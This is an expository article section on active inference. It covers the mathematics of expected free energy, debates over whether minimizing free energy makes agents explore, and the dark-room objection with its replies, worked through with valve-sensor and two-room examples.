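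Dropping only the ambiguity term from expected free energy leaves the risk term, and engineers call minimizing it KL control. This is easy to confuse with maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent's preferences give "open" a probability of 80 percent and "shut" 20 percent. An agent that maximizes expected utility treats these preferences as a ranking, so it does best if the reading is always "open", which has an extrinsic value of −0.32 bits, compared with −0.72 bits for an 80–20 mixture. An agent that minimizes risk treats them as a target to match, so it does best with exactly that mixture, where its risk is zero.

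The 2019 paper *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* reaches a narrower conclusion about the link with Lindley. It finds that minimizing expected free energy amounts to maximizing information gain only if the agent's posterior is exact and the policy fully determines the observations. Otherwise the agent favours observations that are predictable as well as informative. The two results are compatible because they treat the absence of preferences differently. With flat preferences, the agent prefers no reading over another and seeks only information. But if the designer supplies no preferences and lets the agent's own predictions stand in for them, the risk is always zero and G reduces to the ambiguity. The stuck sensor then gets a perfect score of 0, the working sensor gets 0.469 and the random one gets 1. An agent "without preferences" may therefore seek only information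 or favour the stuck sensor, depending on which of these the designer meant.

### From the formula to an agent

Given a model, a set of preferences and exact inference, the algebra of G determines how an agent ranks its policies. Other things being equal, a more informative policy ranks higher, but it does not follow that an agent built with G will explore.

An agent may not choose the policy that G ranks best. At even odds and with flat preferences, the working sensor scores 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) better than the stuck one. An agent that chooses policies with probability proportional to exp(−G) would pick the working sensor about 59 percent of the time and the stuck one 41 percent. Many designers add a parameter, separate from the formula for G, that makes such choices more or less random.

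Preferences can also outweigh information. Expected free energy adds the two terms together, which doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore before it exploits what it knows. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2015 that agents do follow this order, maximizing epistemic value until there is nothing more to gain. In a simulated maze by Corva, however, the informative cue lay off the path to where the agent expected its reward. Information favored the cue by 1.72 nats, but preferences favored moving away from it by 4.49, so the agent's first move was away from the cue.

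A reward for information also has no effect if every action earns the same amount. Corva illustrates this with an agent on a line that can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and whose sensor measures its position with some noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, both actions yield 0.55 nats of information, so the term in G cancels out of the comparison and the agent shows no curiosity. If the objective is unchanged but the sensor model has noise that grows with distance from 0, staying again yields 0.55 nats but moving yields only 0.17, which gives the agent an epistemic reason to stay.

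Approximations can change an agent's objective. To save computation, programmers often have an agent treat its uncertain quantities as independent of one another. In *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021) treated all of these quantities as independent. They found that this simplified the expected free energy so much that the agent became an "outcome-blind certainty seeker", which sought unambiguous states regardless of whether the outcomes matched its preferences.

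## Does minimizing free energy imply exploration? The mathematical results

Minimizing expected free energy (G) favors actions that yield information, because the formula for G subtracts an information gain. Many advocates of active inference make the stronger claim that curiosity follows from minimizing free energy, without being added by hand. According to Millidge and colleagues, these advocates count this as an advantage over other learning methods, whose designers add an exploration bonus simply because it seems to help.

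### The usual argument

Advocates usually argue by reductio that an agent must minimize expected free energy. By the free energy principle, everything in an agent that can change does so in a way that minimizes free energy, including whatever determines its choice of policy. If the agent did not expect its policies to minimize free energy in the future, it would choose policies that failed to do so, and it would not be a free-energy minimizer. The only consistent belief it can hold about its policies is therefore that they will keep free energy low. Since it has not yet made its future observations, it has to average over the ones it predicts, and so it minimizes *expected* free energy.

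The last step of the argument has a gap. Variational free energy (F) is defined for an observation that the agent has already made. It can be extended to predicted observations in more than one way, and the argument supports expected free energy (G) only if G is the right extension.

### Two ways to carry free energy forward

Millidge and colleagues set two requirements for a free energy of future observations. It should be a divergence between the agent's beliefs about hidden states and its generative model, as F is, so that minimizing it improves the beliefs. It should also be an upper bound on surprisal, since low surprisal was the reason for minimizing free energy in the first place. They keep the formula for F, put predicted observations in place of the actual one, and take the average. The result is the *free energy of the future*, shown here above the formula for G:

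free energy of the future = E( ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o, s) )

expected free energy, G = E( ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) )

The formulas differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, and G contains the belief it holds before. The average difference between those beliefs is the information gain, so

G = free energy of the future − information gain

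Millidge and colleagues conclude that G rewards information because someone subtracted the information gain. To show what happens without the subtraction, they split the biased model p̃(o, s) into p̃(o | s) and q(s | π):

free energy of the future = −E( ln p̃(o | s) ) + E( KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)] )

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes this quantity is penalized for learning. F contains the same penalty, but it does no harm there because the observation has already arrived, and the penalty only keeps the agent from changing its beliefs more than the observation warrants. But an agent that is choosing what to observe can avoid the penalty by choosing observations from which it will learn nothing, much as critics predicted in the dark-room problem.

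The penalty depends on how the designer builds p̃(o, s), so it is less general than this formula suggests. The usual derivation of G sets p̃(o, s) to p̃(o) · q(s | o, π), the preferences multiplied by the correct posterior. An appendix to the paper shows that the free energy of the future is then exactly the extrinsic cost, so it neither rewards nor penalizes information gain. The penalty applies when the biased model treats observations as less informative than they are.

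In the valve example from the previous section, the agent starts at even odds on whether the valve is open and has flat preferences over the two readings. Suppose its biased model is p̃(o) · q(s | π), in which the preferred readings are independent of the valve's position. The free energy of the future is then 1.531 bits for the sensor that is right 90 percent of the time and 1 bit for both the stuck sensor and the random one, so an agent that minimizes it avoids the only sensor that works. Under the same model, G is 1 bit for all three, so an agent that minimizes G has no reason to prefer the working sensor either. Whether the agent explores therefore depends on the biased model as well as on the choice between the two formulas.

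### The wrong side of surprisal

The quantity that matters for the free energy principle is the average surprisal of future observations under the preferences, which is the extrinsic cost. Both formulas equal this cost plus a correction:

free energy of the future = extrinsic cost + posterior error

G = extrinsic cost + posterior error − information gain

The posterior error is the divergence between the agent's approximate posterior and the exact one. It is never negative, so the free energy of the future is never below the extrinsic cost. Lowering the free energy of the future either improves the approximation or lowers the surprisal, as lowering F does in perception.

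G exceeds the extrinsic cost only while the posterior error exceeds the information gain. Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because inference shrinks the error while the agent seeks out information. Usually G is a lower bound on the extrinsic cost, so reducing G does not necessarily reduce that cost. When the agent chooses the working valve sensor over a useless one, it widens the gap between G and the extrinsic cost by 0.531 bits but does not change the surprisal.

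A defender can reply that the gap closes once the agent has nothing left to learn, and that what it learned may have helped it find better observations. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but point out that it is the usual argument for any exploration bonus, namely that exploring sacrifices something now for a possible benefit later.

They also examine attempts to derive G directly. To prove that F bounds surprisal, one multiplies and divides by the agent's posterior. Using the predicted distribution q(s | π) instead gives the right expression for G inside the average, but the average then treats observations and states as independent. To repair this, one can assume that observations and states are independent, or that an observation doesn't change the agent's belief. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, which removes the term the derivation was supposed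 to explain.

### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues offer a replacement that starts from a different idea: an agent should act so that the future it predicts matches the future it wants. Their *free energy of the expected future* is the divergence between the two:

free energy of the expected future = KL[q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s)]

Once an observation has arrived, this quantity reduces to F, so an agent could use a single objective for perception and planning, which G does not allow. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could argue that the free energy principle requires it. The quantity also splits into a term for preferences and the same information gain as in G, with the same minus sign, so they conclude that the two objectives produce identical exploration.

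That conclusion holds for the information term but not for the whole objective. The new term for preferences also rewards noise in the observations, so that the free energy of the expected future equals G minus the ambiguity. Since G is risk plus ambiguity, only the risk remains. With exact inference and the usual biased model, the three objectives give the valve's sensors these scores, in bits:

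| Sensor, at even odds and with flat preferences | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Stuck on "open" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lower is better, and only G is lower for the working sensor than for the other two. The free energy of the future is the same for all three, and the free energy of the expected future is the same for the working sensor as for a coin toss.

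Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, addresses the same difficulty. The expected free energy G is not a true divergence, which makes it awkward to use with standard inference software. Kouw shows that adding the missing distribution over observations turns G into a proper variational free energy, but the observation noise then cancels exactly, leaving only the part concerned with goals.

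### The unification problem

Papers on active inference define G in at least four ways, and an objection to one definition might not affect another. Champion and colleagues call the search for a single source of all four the *unification problem*. Risk over observations, one of the two starting points described earlier, yields all four formulas. The other starting point, risk over states, does not yield the formula with an explicit information gain.

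In the 2026 version of their paper, Champion and colleagues also look for a justification of each definition. They find a derivation for risk over states in a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. The derivation assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. They find none for risk over observations, which rests on its intuitive appeal, even though only this definition yields the information gain. The derivation for risk over states does not carry over, because risk over states is only an upper bound on risk over observations.

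The unified account also limits how strongly an agent can prefer a particular reading, as the valve showed, and a designer who exceeds the limit gets impossible probabilities. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor identifies each of two states correctly 60 percent of the time, and the designer sets the preferred probability of one reading at 80 percent. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Working programs avoid the problem by using preferences over states or over observations, but not both. Champion and colleagues stress that both kinds of program are coherent, but that one cannot always be translated into the other.

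More seriously, older presentations wrongly assumed that the model with preferences has the same likelihood and posterior as the ordinary model. Champion and colleagues prove that the two models must then have the same prior over states, so the agent's preferences are the same as its prior predictions.

Friston's group replies with an argument from physics that derives G from the probabilities of whole paths through time. In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues still say that G inherits its form from this "path integral formulation". Champion and colleagues accept that the derivation unifies the definitions, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations, where each observation identifies the underlying state and ambiguity is therefore close to zero. Friston's group keeps the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out such unambiguous conditions. This is a reason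 to want the term in noisy environments, but it doesn't derive the term for them.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives a sympathetic account of why F and G should differ. An agent uses G to form a prior belief about which policy it will pursue, then uses F to revise that belief using evidence. So G contains the predicted distribution over states, whereas F contains the posterior. This explains how an agent can use both quantities without counting anything twice, but it assumes that the prior over policies should have the form of G.

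### Curiosity as a prior

Another group of researchers, mostly at Eindhoven University of Technology, keeps F as the only objective and changes the model instead. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add the agent's preferences and three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

- a policy gets more weight the higher the entropy of the states it might lead to, in proportion to exp(entropy);
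- a state gets less weight the noisier its observations, in proportion to exp(−entropy);
- an observation and state together get more weight the more they would change the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters, in proportion to exp(KL divergence).

Each extra nat of entropy in a state's observations thus divides its weight by about 2.7. When the agent minimizes F for the enlarged model, the logarithms turn these weights into added terms, and F becomes the average G of the agent's policies plus a complexity term that penalizes moving its beliefs away from the ordinary model. De Vries and colleagues say this restores consistency with the free energy principle, because planning is now the same process as perception.

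The theorem is correct, but the agent's curiosity comes from the priors. Each prior is chosen to cancel one of three terms left over in the proof. If the signs of the exponents were reversed, the same algebra would produce an agent that avoids information. The priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas a prior normally describes what an agent believes before it starts.

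A successor paper by some of the same researchers, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), proves that adding the epistemic priors is exactly equivalent to keeping the model unchanged and adding entropy terms to the objective. Without those terms, minimizing F gives KL control, which provides no incentive to gather information. The paper attributes what is distinctive about active inference entirely to the choice of entropy terms. It also shows that the epistemic terms are not enough for proper planning, because without a further correction the agent will count on lucky events that its actions cannot bring about. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to more kinds of parameters and describes the strategy as keeping the objective and changing the model.

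*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), the reviewed version of the theorem, reports simulations that test the effect of the epistemic priors. In one, agents moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that revealed which arm. Over 200 runs, an agent that minimized F with the epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. An agent that minimized F with preferences alone never visited the cue and found the reward 48 percent of the time. Adding only the planning correction still produced no cue visits. In a larger grid, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, agents with the epistemic priors and agents with only the planning correction both succeeded in 89 percent of runs. In that grid, the agent came across the key and door as it moved around and had no separate cue to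 consult.

Kouw's method makes the added curiosity adjustable. It minimizes a free energy that contains no reward for information, but requires the average information gained from the agent's observations to be at least the entropy of its preferences. This requirement becomes a weight on the information gain. At a weight of 0 the agent has no epistemic drive, and at a weight of 1 it chooses as an agent minimizing G would. But the weight is often something other than 1. In the valve example, flat preferences have an entropy of 1 bit and the best sensor supplies only 0.531 bits, so no policy can satisfy the requirement, and the weight rises to whatever cap the programmer has set (1,000 in Kouw's experiments). An agent with very definite preferences may meet the requirement without any epistemic drive, which gives a weight of 0. Nothing in the free energy requires the weight to be 1, as it is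 in G.

### How close G comes to maximizing reward

Nuijten and colleagues conclude from their mazes that epistemic priors are necessary for gathering information. That is true of the objectives they compared, but an agent that cares only about reward will visit a cue if it can plan to act on what it learns, as in the lever game in the previous section. The best such planner follows the *Bayes-optimal policy*. For each action, it considers what it might observe, how its beliefs would change and what it would then do.

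Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes G as given and asks how much reward an agent loses by minimizing it. Wei compares the Bayes-optimal policy with an "open-loop" policy, which plans as though the agent will make no further observations. The open-loop agent still observes and updates its beliefs later, but its plans don't account for this, so it undervalues cues. The value of information is the difference in expected reward between planning with and without future observations.

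Standard G also uses open-loop planning, but it adds the information gain to the reward. Wei argues that this helps because an observation that barely changes the agent's beliefs cannot be worth much reward. The value of foreseeing the next observation lies between zero and a limit proportional to the square root of the information gain. The information gain can therefore substitute for the value that open-loop planning misses, but only roughly, because a highly informative observation can still be worth nothing to the agent.

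The main theorem puts upper limits on the reward that each agent loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. Both limits contain the same information term, but the limit for G reduces it. If the largest reward is 1 and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, the reduction is a ninth. With a discount factor of 0.99, which means planning much further ahead, it is about one percent. These are worst-case limits, so the real improvement could be larger, but a smaller upper limit does not prove that the agent loses less reward.

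The theorem also needs strong assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are strong enough to keep information from distracting it, and that every action the agents take in every situation they meet brings at least 2 nats of information. An observation needs at least eight possible values to carry that much. The working valve sensor brings 0.368 nats, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can bring at most 0.693. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many practical problems the uncertainty soon disappears, and all three policies then behave much alike.

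In one of Nuijten and colleagues' mazes, the substitute worked only in part. Moves could fail at random, so a good agent had to adapt as it went. A standard planner that scored fixed sequences of actions by G visited the cue in 66 percent of runs. Nuijten and colleagues explain that it could not anticipate reacting to the cue, so it often took a smaller, safe reward instead. Sophisticated inference, which plans over future beliefs, visited the cue every time.

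But an agent that plans over its future beliefs already accounts for how information will affect its later rewards. Sophisticated inference adds the information gain to this, so Wei no longer treats it as an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy, and the agent may collect more information than the task warrants. The designer can limit this by sharpening the preferences. If the probability of a preferred observation is proportional to exp(λ × reward), the information gain has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward, so doubling λ halves that weight.

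*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) considers the limit in which preferences become infinitely sharp. With exact inference and known dynamics, standard active inference then maximizes reward one step ahead but not further, while a recursive scheme such as sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps. The reward for information becomes negligible in this limit, so the optimality proof applies to agents that place almost no value on information for its own sake.

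### Which functional describes an agent?

The proofs show that minimizing free energy does not by itself make an agent explore. Whether it explores depends on which functional it minimizes and on the model and preferences used in that functional. The proofs do not establish which functional, if any, describes an animal or a person. Millidge and colleagues leave open which functional the free energy principle requires, and allow that the older, continuous-time version of the theory may contain a justification for G that their discrete-time analysis misses.

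Behavior could narrow the choice in a task with a cue that no later decision depends on. An agent that minimizes G will give up some reward to see the cue, while a Bayes-optimal reward-maximizer will not. A task like the T-maze would not help, because its cue leads to a reward and a good reward-maximizer visits it too.

Even that would not single out G, since other formulas also produce agents that explore without a reward. Kiefer compares G with *empowerment*, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. An agent with no preferences that follows G seeks observations that reveal the hidden state, whereas one that maximizes empowerment seeks situations in which its own actions determine what it will observe. If the agent had a handle that reliably set the valve, its empowerment through the 90 percent sensor would be 0.531 bits. This is the same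 as the epistemic value of reading the valve at even odds, but turning the handle would tell the agent nothing about where the valve had been.

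## The dark-room thought experiment and the replies

The dark-room objection is older than expected free energy. Its target was the simpler claim that everything an animal does reduces its surprise:

1. Agents do everything they do in order to minimize surprise.
2. In a dark, silent, unchanging room, an agent can predict almost everything it will sense, so almost nothing surprises it.
3. An agent that minimizes surprise should therefore find such a room and stay there.
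4. People and most other animals do not do this, and would starve if they did.
5. So they do not do everything in order to minimize surprise.

Most defenders of active inference argue that the dark room is surprising. Some add that agents minimize surprise over the long run, which can mean leaving the room now.

### From a footnote to a dilemma

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) traces the dark-room idea to a 1992 footnote by David Mumford, who compared a cortex that predicted the world perfectly to a mind in Nirvana. Mumford offered the comparison as an observation rather than an objection.

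Thornton (2010), in *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, raised the problem behind the dark room without mentioning one. Friston had argued that a brain acquires a model of the causes of its sensations by minimizing free energy. Thornton pointed out that free energy is defined only over a given range of possible causes, and that the theory has no principle for choosing this range. An agent could then come to match the structure of the world only if it already matched it. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, answered that the form of the agent's model sets the range, and that learning, brain development and natural selection all improve this form by minimizing free energy, each over a longer period than the last.

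*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) made the dark room the center of the dispute. The paper is a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton presented a dilemma. If agents can interpret their sensations in any way, then any behavior is unsurprising under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition. If they don't interpret their sensations and go only by how often each one occurs, they should block their senses or move to the nearest dark room.

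Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, directed the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the mind's core aim is to reduce errors in its predictions. They rejected the obvious answer, that hunger would drive the agent out, because hunger is easy to predict. They quoted Klein's forecast for someone lying in the dark: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A hungry person would clearly leave, but the theory has to explain why minimizing prediction error would make them do so.

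The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in his 2024 book *Living on Earth* and concluded that perception and action cannot serve only to reduce surprise because "there's more to life than that".

### Two rooms

Expected free energy (G) lets us calculate what an agent would do. Suppose it can sit in a dark room, where it always observes "dark", or in a lit room with an object that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. In the lit room it observes either "left" or "right", and is correct 90 percent of the time.

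If the agent has no preference among them, each has a preferred probability of one third and an extrinsic cost of 1.585 bits. The dark room provides no information, so its score is 1.585 bits. Looking around the lit room provides 0.531 bits, as the valve sensor did, so its score is 1.054 bits. Lower scores are better, so the agent leaves the dark room.

If "dark" now has a preferred probability of 0.98 and each lit sight 0.01, the dark room scores 0.029 and the lit room 6.113, so the agent stays in the dark room. In general, it leaves only if the preferred probability of "dark" is less than 1.445 (2^0.531) times that of each lit sight.

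| Preferences and knowledge | Dark room | Lit room | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, object's side unknown | 1.585 | 1.054 | Lit |
| Flat, object known and still | 1.585 | 1.585 | Tie |
| "Dark" 0.98, side unknown | 0.029 | 6.113 | Dark |
| "Dark" 0.02, side unknown | 5.644 | 0.498 | Lit |
| "Dark" 0.02, object known and still | 5.644 | 1.029 | Lit |
| Copied from the agent's own predictions, side unknown | 0 | 0.469 | Dark |

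In the last row the agent's own predictions serve as its preferences, so it favors the dark room just as it would favor the stuck valve sensor. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a similar case in which a learning agent prefers the transitions its world model is most certain about. Minimizing G then keeps the agent in the part of its environment where it expects the least surprise. The paper identifies this as the dark-room problem and offers a scaling parameter to avoid it, but the designer chooses to add that parameter, and it does not follow from minimizing G.

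### "We do not expect to live in the dark"

Friston's main reply in the 2012 dialogue is that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. In a dark room, the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is low for any agent, but the average surprise under a model m, which Friston writes as H(s | m), is low only if the model predicts darkness. Some animals, including cave-dwelling troglophiles, have such models. A human in a dark room is more like a football fan who is surprised to find the stadium empty, even though very little is happening there.

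In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) use the same distinction to argue that the dark-room problem is a misapprehension. An agent's prior beliefs determine what surprises it, and some of these beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration, may be innate. Most agents would therefore be very surprised to find themselves starving in the dark, however predictable the darkness was.

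The two-room example supports this reply. An agent that gives "dark" a preferred probability of 0.02 leaves the dark room and stays out even after it has learned everything about the object. A preference for light is therefore a more lasting reason to leave than curiosity.

But "expect" has to mean "want" here. A prisoner in an unlit cell soon learns to predict darkness. If surprise depended on such predictions, the darkness would stop being surprising within days, and the prisoner would no longer have any reason to escape.

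Expecting a changing world, as Friston says an animal's model must, may not be enough to keep an agent out of the dark either. Suppose an agent's preferences give darkness a probability of one third and divide the rest equally among a thousand different sights. Each sight then has a preferred probability of 1 in 1,500 and a surprisal of 10.55 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for darkness. If all the sights are equally likely and each identifies a different hidden state, the information gain of 9.97 bits exceeds the difference, and the agent leaves. Once it has nothing left to learn, it goes back to the dark, although its preferences favor light two to one overall.

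Recent restatements of the reply often combine it with an appeal to curiosity. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name, answers Godfrey-Smith by saying that human models include a preference for light. Lundh also quotes Friston's remark that the first thing anyone would do in a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves uncertainty. These two reasons can lead to different behavior, since someone who prefers light will leave it on, while someone who only wants to know what is in the room has no reason to do so after looking around. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly credit expected free energy with solving the problem, but their explanation, that humans do not expect to spend long in dark rooms, "although a bat might", relies on the agent's preferences rather than its curiosity.

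### If the priors can be anything

Critics reply that the theory can fit any behavior, because a theorist can always find preferences that match what an agent did. If the agent in the example leaves, the theorist concludes that it prefers "dark" by a factor of less than 1.445, and if it stays, by a larger factor.

In the dialogue, Thornton illustrated this with four camera robots at a football stadium. Each detects a pink blob in the corner of its image and acts to reduce its surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently.

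- The first goes by how light falls on solid objects. It finds the blob mildly surprising and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view.
- The second goes by the statistics of the image itself. It finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing.
- The third expects every patch of color to have a texture, so it wanders around until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands the world much as people do. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

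Friston answered that only one of these models would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark agreed that selection narrows the choice, but objected that someone must first specify the niche and the period over which to average. A wood contains many kinds of animal, each adapted in its own way, and Clark doubted that the principle could identify one as optimal.

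Natural selection is the best available answer to the charge that the theory can explain any behaviour, but it does not select for low surprise as such. Klein notes that organisms have to reproduce as well as persist, and that the free energy principle barely addresses reproduction. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw gave other counterexamples in 2012, asking whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in, and whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) suggests that a deeper expectation of having enough to eat could outweigh the shallower expectation of being poor. That may be right, but if theorists can decide afterwards which expectation was deeper, they can explain refusing the ticket just as easily.

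Sun and Firestone compare the reply to B. F. Skinner's defense of his claim that reinforcement explains all behavior. People talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them, and Skinner explained this as self-reinforcement. Noam Chomsky objected that reinforcement had then lost its explanatory force, since one could say the same of anything people do. Sun and Firestone think self-prediction has the same weakness. If we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will leave them, then we also dance because we predict that we will not stay still. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) make a similar criticism of predictive processing as a whole, describing it as a universal modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom.

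Utility theories are similarly flexible, since an economist can say that someone who stays in a dark room must like it there. The reply therefore explains at least as much as an ordinary appeal to desires does. But economists do not usually claim to derive people's tastes from a single principle, whereas Friston claimed in the dialogue that his theory needs no principle beyond minimizing free energy.

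### Curiosity as the way out

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that Sun and Firestone overlooked planning. An agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to consider what it will observe later, which it can do better if it understands its surroundings. It therefore minimizes expected free energy, which favors actions that provide information, so it will leave the dark room even if its prediction errors rise for a while.

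In the two-room example, an agent with flat preferences leaves the dark room. Its first look is worth 0.531 bits and makes it 90 percent sure where the object is. A second look is worth only 0.211 bits, so at that point an agent that preferred "dark" by a factor of more than 1.16 would go back. Once the agent knows where the object is, and if the object cannot move, the two rooms score the same under flat preferences, and it has no reason to choose one over the other.

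A longer horizon helps only if there is still something to learn. Suppose the agent prefers "dark" by a factor of just 1.1, so that each look in the lit room carries a penalty of 0.14 bits relative to a moment in the dark. If the object is still, the agent can learn at most 1 bit about it in total, so the penalty for staying in the lit room exceeds any possible information gain after seven looks. If the object kept moving, each look could provide new information, and the agent might have reason to stay.

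The argument also assumes that the agent minimizes the right quantity. Seth and colleagues say that the information terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics. Three of the four also wrote the 2020 paper by Millidge and colleagues, which concluded that they do not. Under the version of that paper's free energy of the future that penalizes information, the lit room would score 2.116 bits and the dark room 1.585, so even an agent with flat preferences would stay in the dark room. Seth and colleagues acknowledge several candidate quantities and say that experiments could show which one best describes how agents leave dark rooms.

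Schwartenbeck and colleagues had found another source of exploration seven years earlier. Their agent minimizes the divergence of likely outcomes from preferred ones, which rewards it for having a wide range of possible outcomes. They suggest that this is why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars, since chocolate bars differ less in value. If we treat the three observations as outcomes and keep the preferences flat, the divergence is 1.585 bits for the dark room and 0.585 for the lit one. After the agent has located the object, the lit room still scores better, at 1.116, but only because the agent's faulty eyesight still varies what it sees. This agent therefore leaves the dark room for variety, whether or not it learns anything. A broken projector that showed darkness, left and right with equal probability would score 0, the best possible.

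Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that Seth and colleagues never say how far ahead agents look. The horizon could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and a theorist could choose whichever fits. They add that people do many things that teach them little, such as replaying a favorite song, and that a terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip has little time left to use better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach will "perhaps not" explain riding rollercoasters and reading poetry in detail, but they call such behavior rare, while Sun and Firestone consider it central to human life.

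The example supports Sun and Firestone's point about familiar pleasures. Someone who knows a song by heart gains almost no information from playing it again, so within G only their preferences can explain why they do. Curiosity explains why an agent might leave the dark room to explore, but not why it would stay out once it knew the world outside.

### Expecting things to go well

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) give Sun and Firestone a different reply, arguing that agents have to be optimistic. During a famine, for example, a person's body continues to predict adequate glucose, and the mismatch drives the search for food. Such beliefs are useful because they can bring about their own evidence. The paper compares this to the placebo effect, in which confident expectations of relief can alter responses as far down as the spinal cord. An agent that is too optimistic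 is disappointed and then becomes less confident in similar predictions.

They also suggest that agents come to expect *progress* in reducing error, which gives them another reason to prefer rich surroundings. In the dark room, error is already near zero and cannot fall further. In the lit room, the agent's uncertainty about the object starts at 1 bit and falls to an average of 0.469 bits after one look and 0.258 after two. An agent that valued progress would leave the dark room, and it would also ignore the broken projector, whose errors never shrink. However, an agent that cares only about the level of its error has no reason to raise it just to lower it again. The value it places on progress must come from something other than minimizing error, and that value runs out when the agent has learned all it can about the room.

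Sun and Firestone respond with a "Homeostatic Room", which has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else a body needs. Every bodily prediction comes true there, but most people would still want to leave. A defender of the prediction account can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes. But what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day alone in meditation, while someone else would predict a feast. Sun and Firestone conclude that optimism explains why people would leave the room only by reintroducing the desires that prediction was supposed to replace.

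Pessimistic predictions are a further difficulty. People who expect to drink too much tonight often bring less cash or ask their friends to watch them. If predictions make us act to fulfill them, these people should instead drink more, and the friends they have warned should encourage them. The usual planning agents avoid this problem because a predicted hangover can have a high probability in the model and a low one in the preferences. It remains a problem for the view that a single kind of state serves as both prediction and preference, which Van de Cruys and colleagues defend in the same letter.

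In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) are more sympathetic, but their account also shows the limits of the reply. They treat optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, as basic to agents that seek evidence for their own models. Researchers have observed this bias in animals from rats to bees. It helps by making agents try things, but only where there are enough good outcomes to find, so an optimist would benefit from leaving a dark room only if there were food outside. Fisher and Hohwy cite research in which optimism helped people maintain their immune response under brief stress, but was associated with a weaker response than pessimism when the stress lasted more than a week.

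Fisher and Hohwy also distinguish optimism from the "wishful thinking" that active inference attributes to all agents. Wishful thinking in their sense is neutral, so an agent could wish for doom and gloom and seek it out. This leaves Sun and Firestone's question open, because the theory alone does not determine whether an agent wishes for a feast or a dark room.

### Can predictions replace desires?

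Klein has asked for years whether predictions can play the role of desires, a question behind much of this dispute. In his 2018 paper, he argues that predictive coding accounts of the brain either fail to match how people behave or require impossible amounts of computation. He allows that the free energy principle might escape this objection, but only as an idealization that is useful though literally false, like the frictionless plane.

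Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe a later argument of Klein's about learning what to value. Suppose a person drinks because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist contrary evidence, or a long thirst would teach the person to stop predicting a drink, and they would never go and get one. But a person who learns that the water is contaminated should stop acting on the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but people also refuse water during religious fasts and hunger strikes, and the exceptions would never end. Someone whose desires are separate from their beliefs can stop wanting the water without changing their other beliefs.

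Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that predictions differ in *precision*, the confidence the brain assigns to them. In a hunger striker, a political commitment temporarily has more precision than the body's predictions about food. This allows behavior to change without an endless list of exceptions, but what raises the commitment's precision still needs explaining. If the explanation is that the political cause now matters more to the striker than eating, it still relies on desire.

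Klein's unpublished letter *Predictive Processing* (2020) adds a worry about speed. In standard accounts, higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to find the right answer, which is dangerous when a lion is approaching. If the signal describes the whole difference, it uses as much capacity as sending the sensory input directly. This argument concerns how brains transmit signals and does not affect a computer program that minimizes G.

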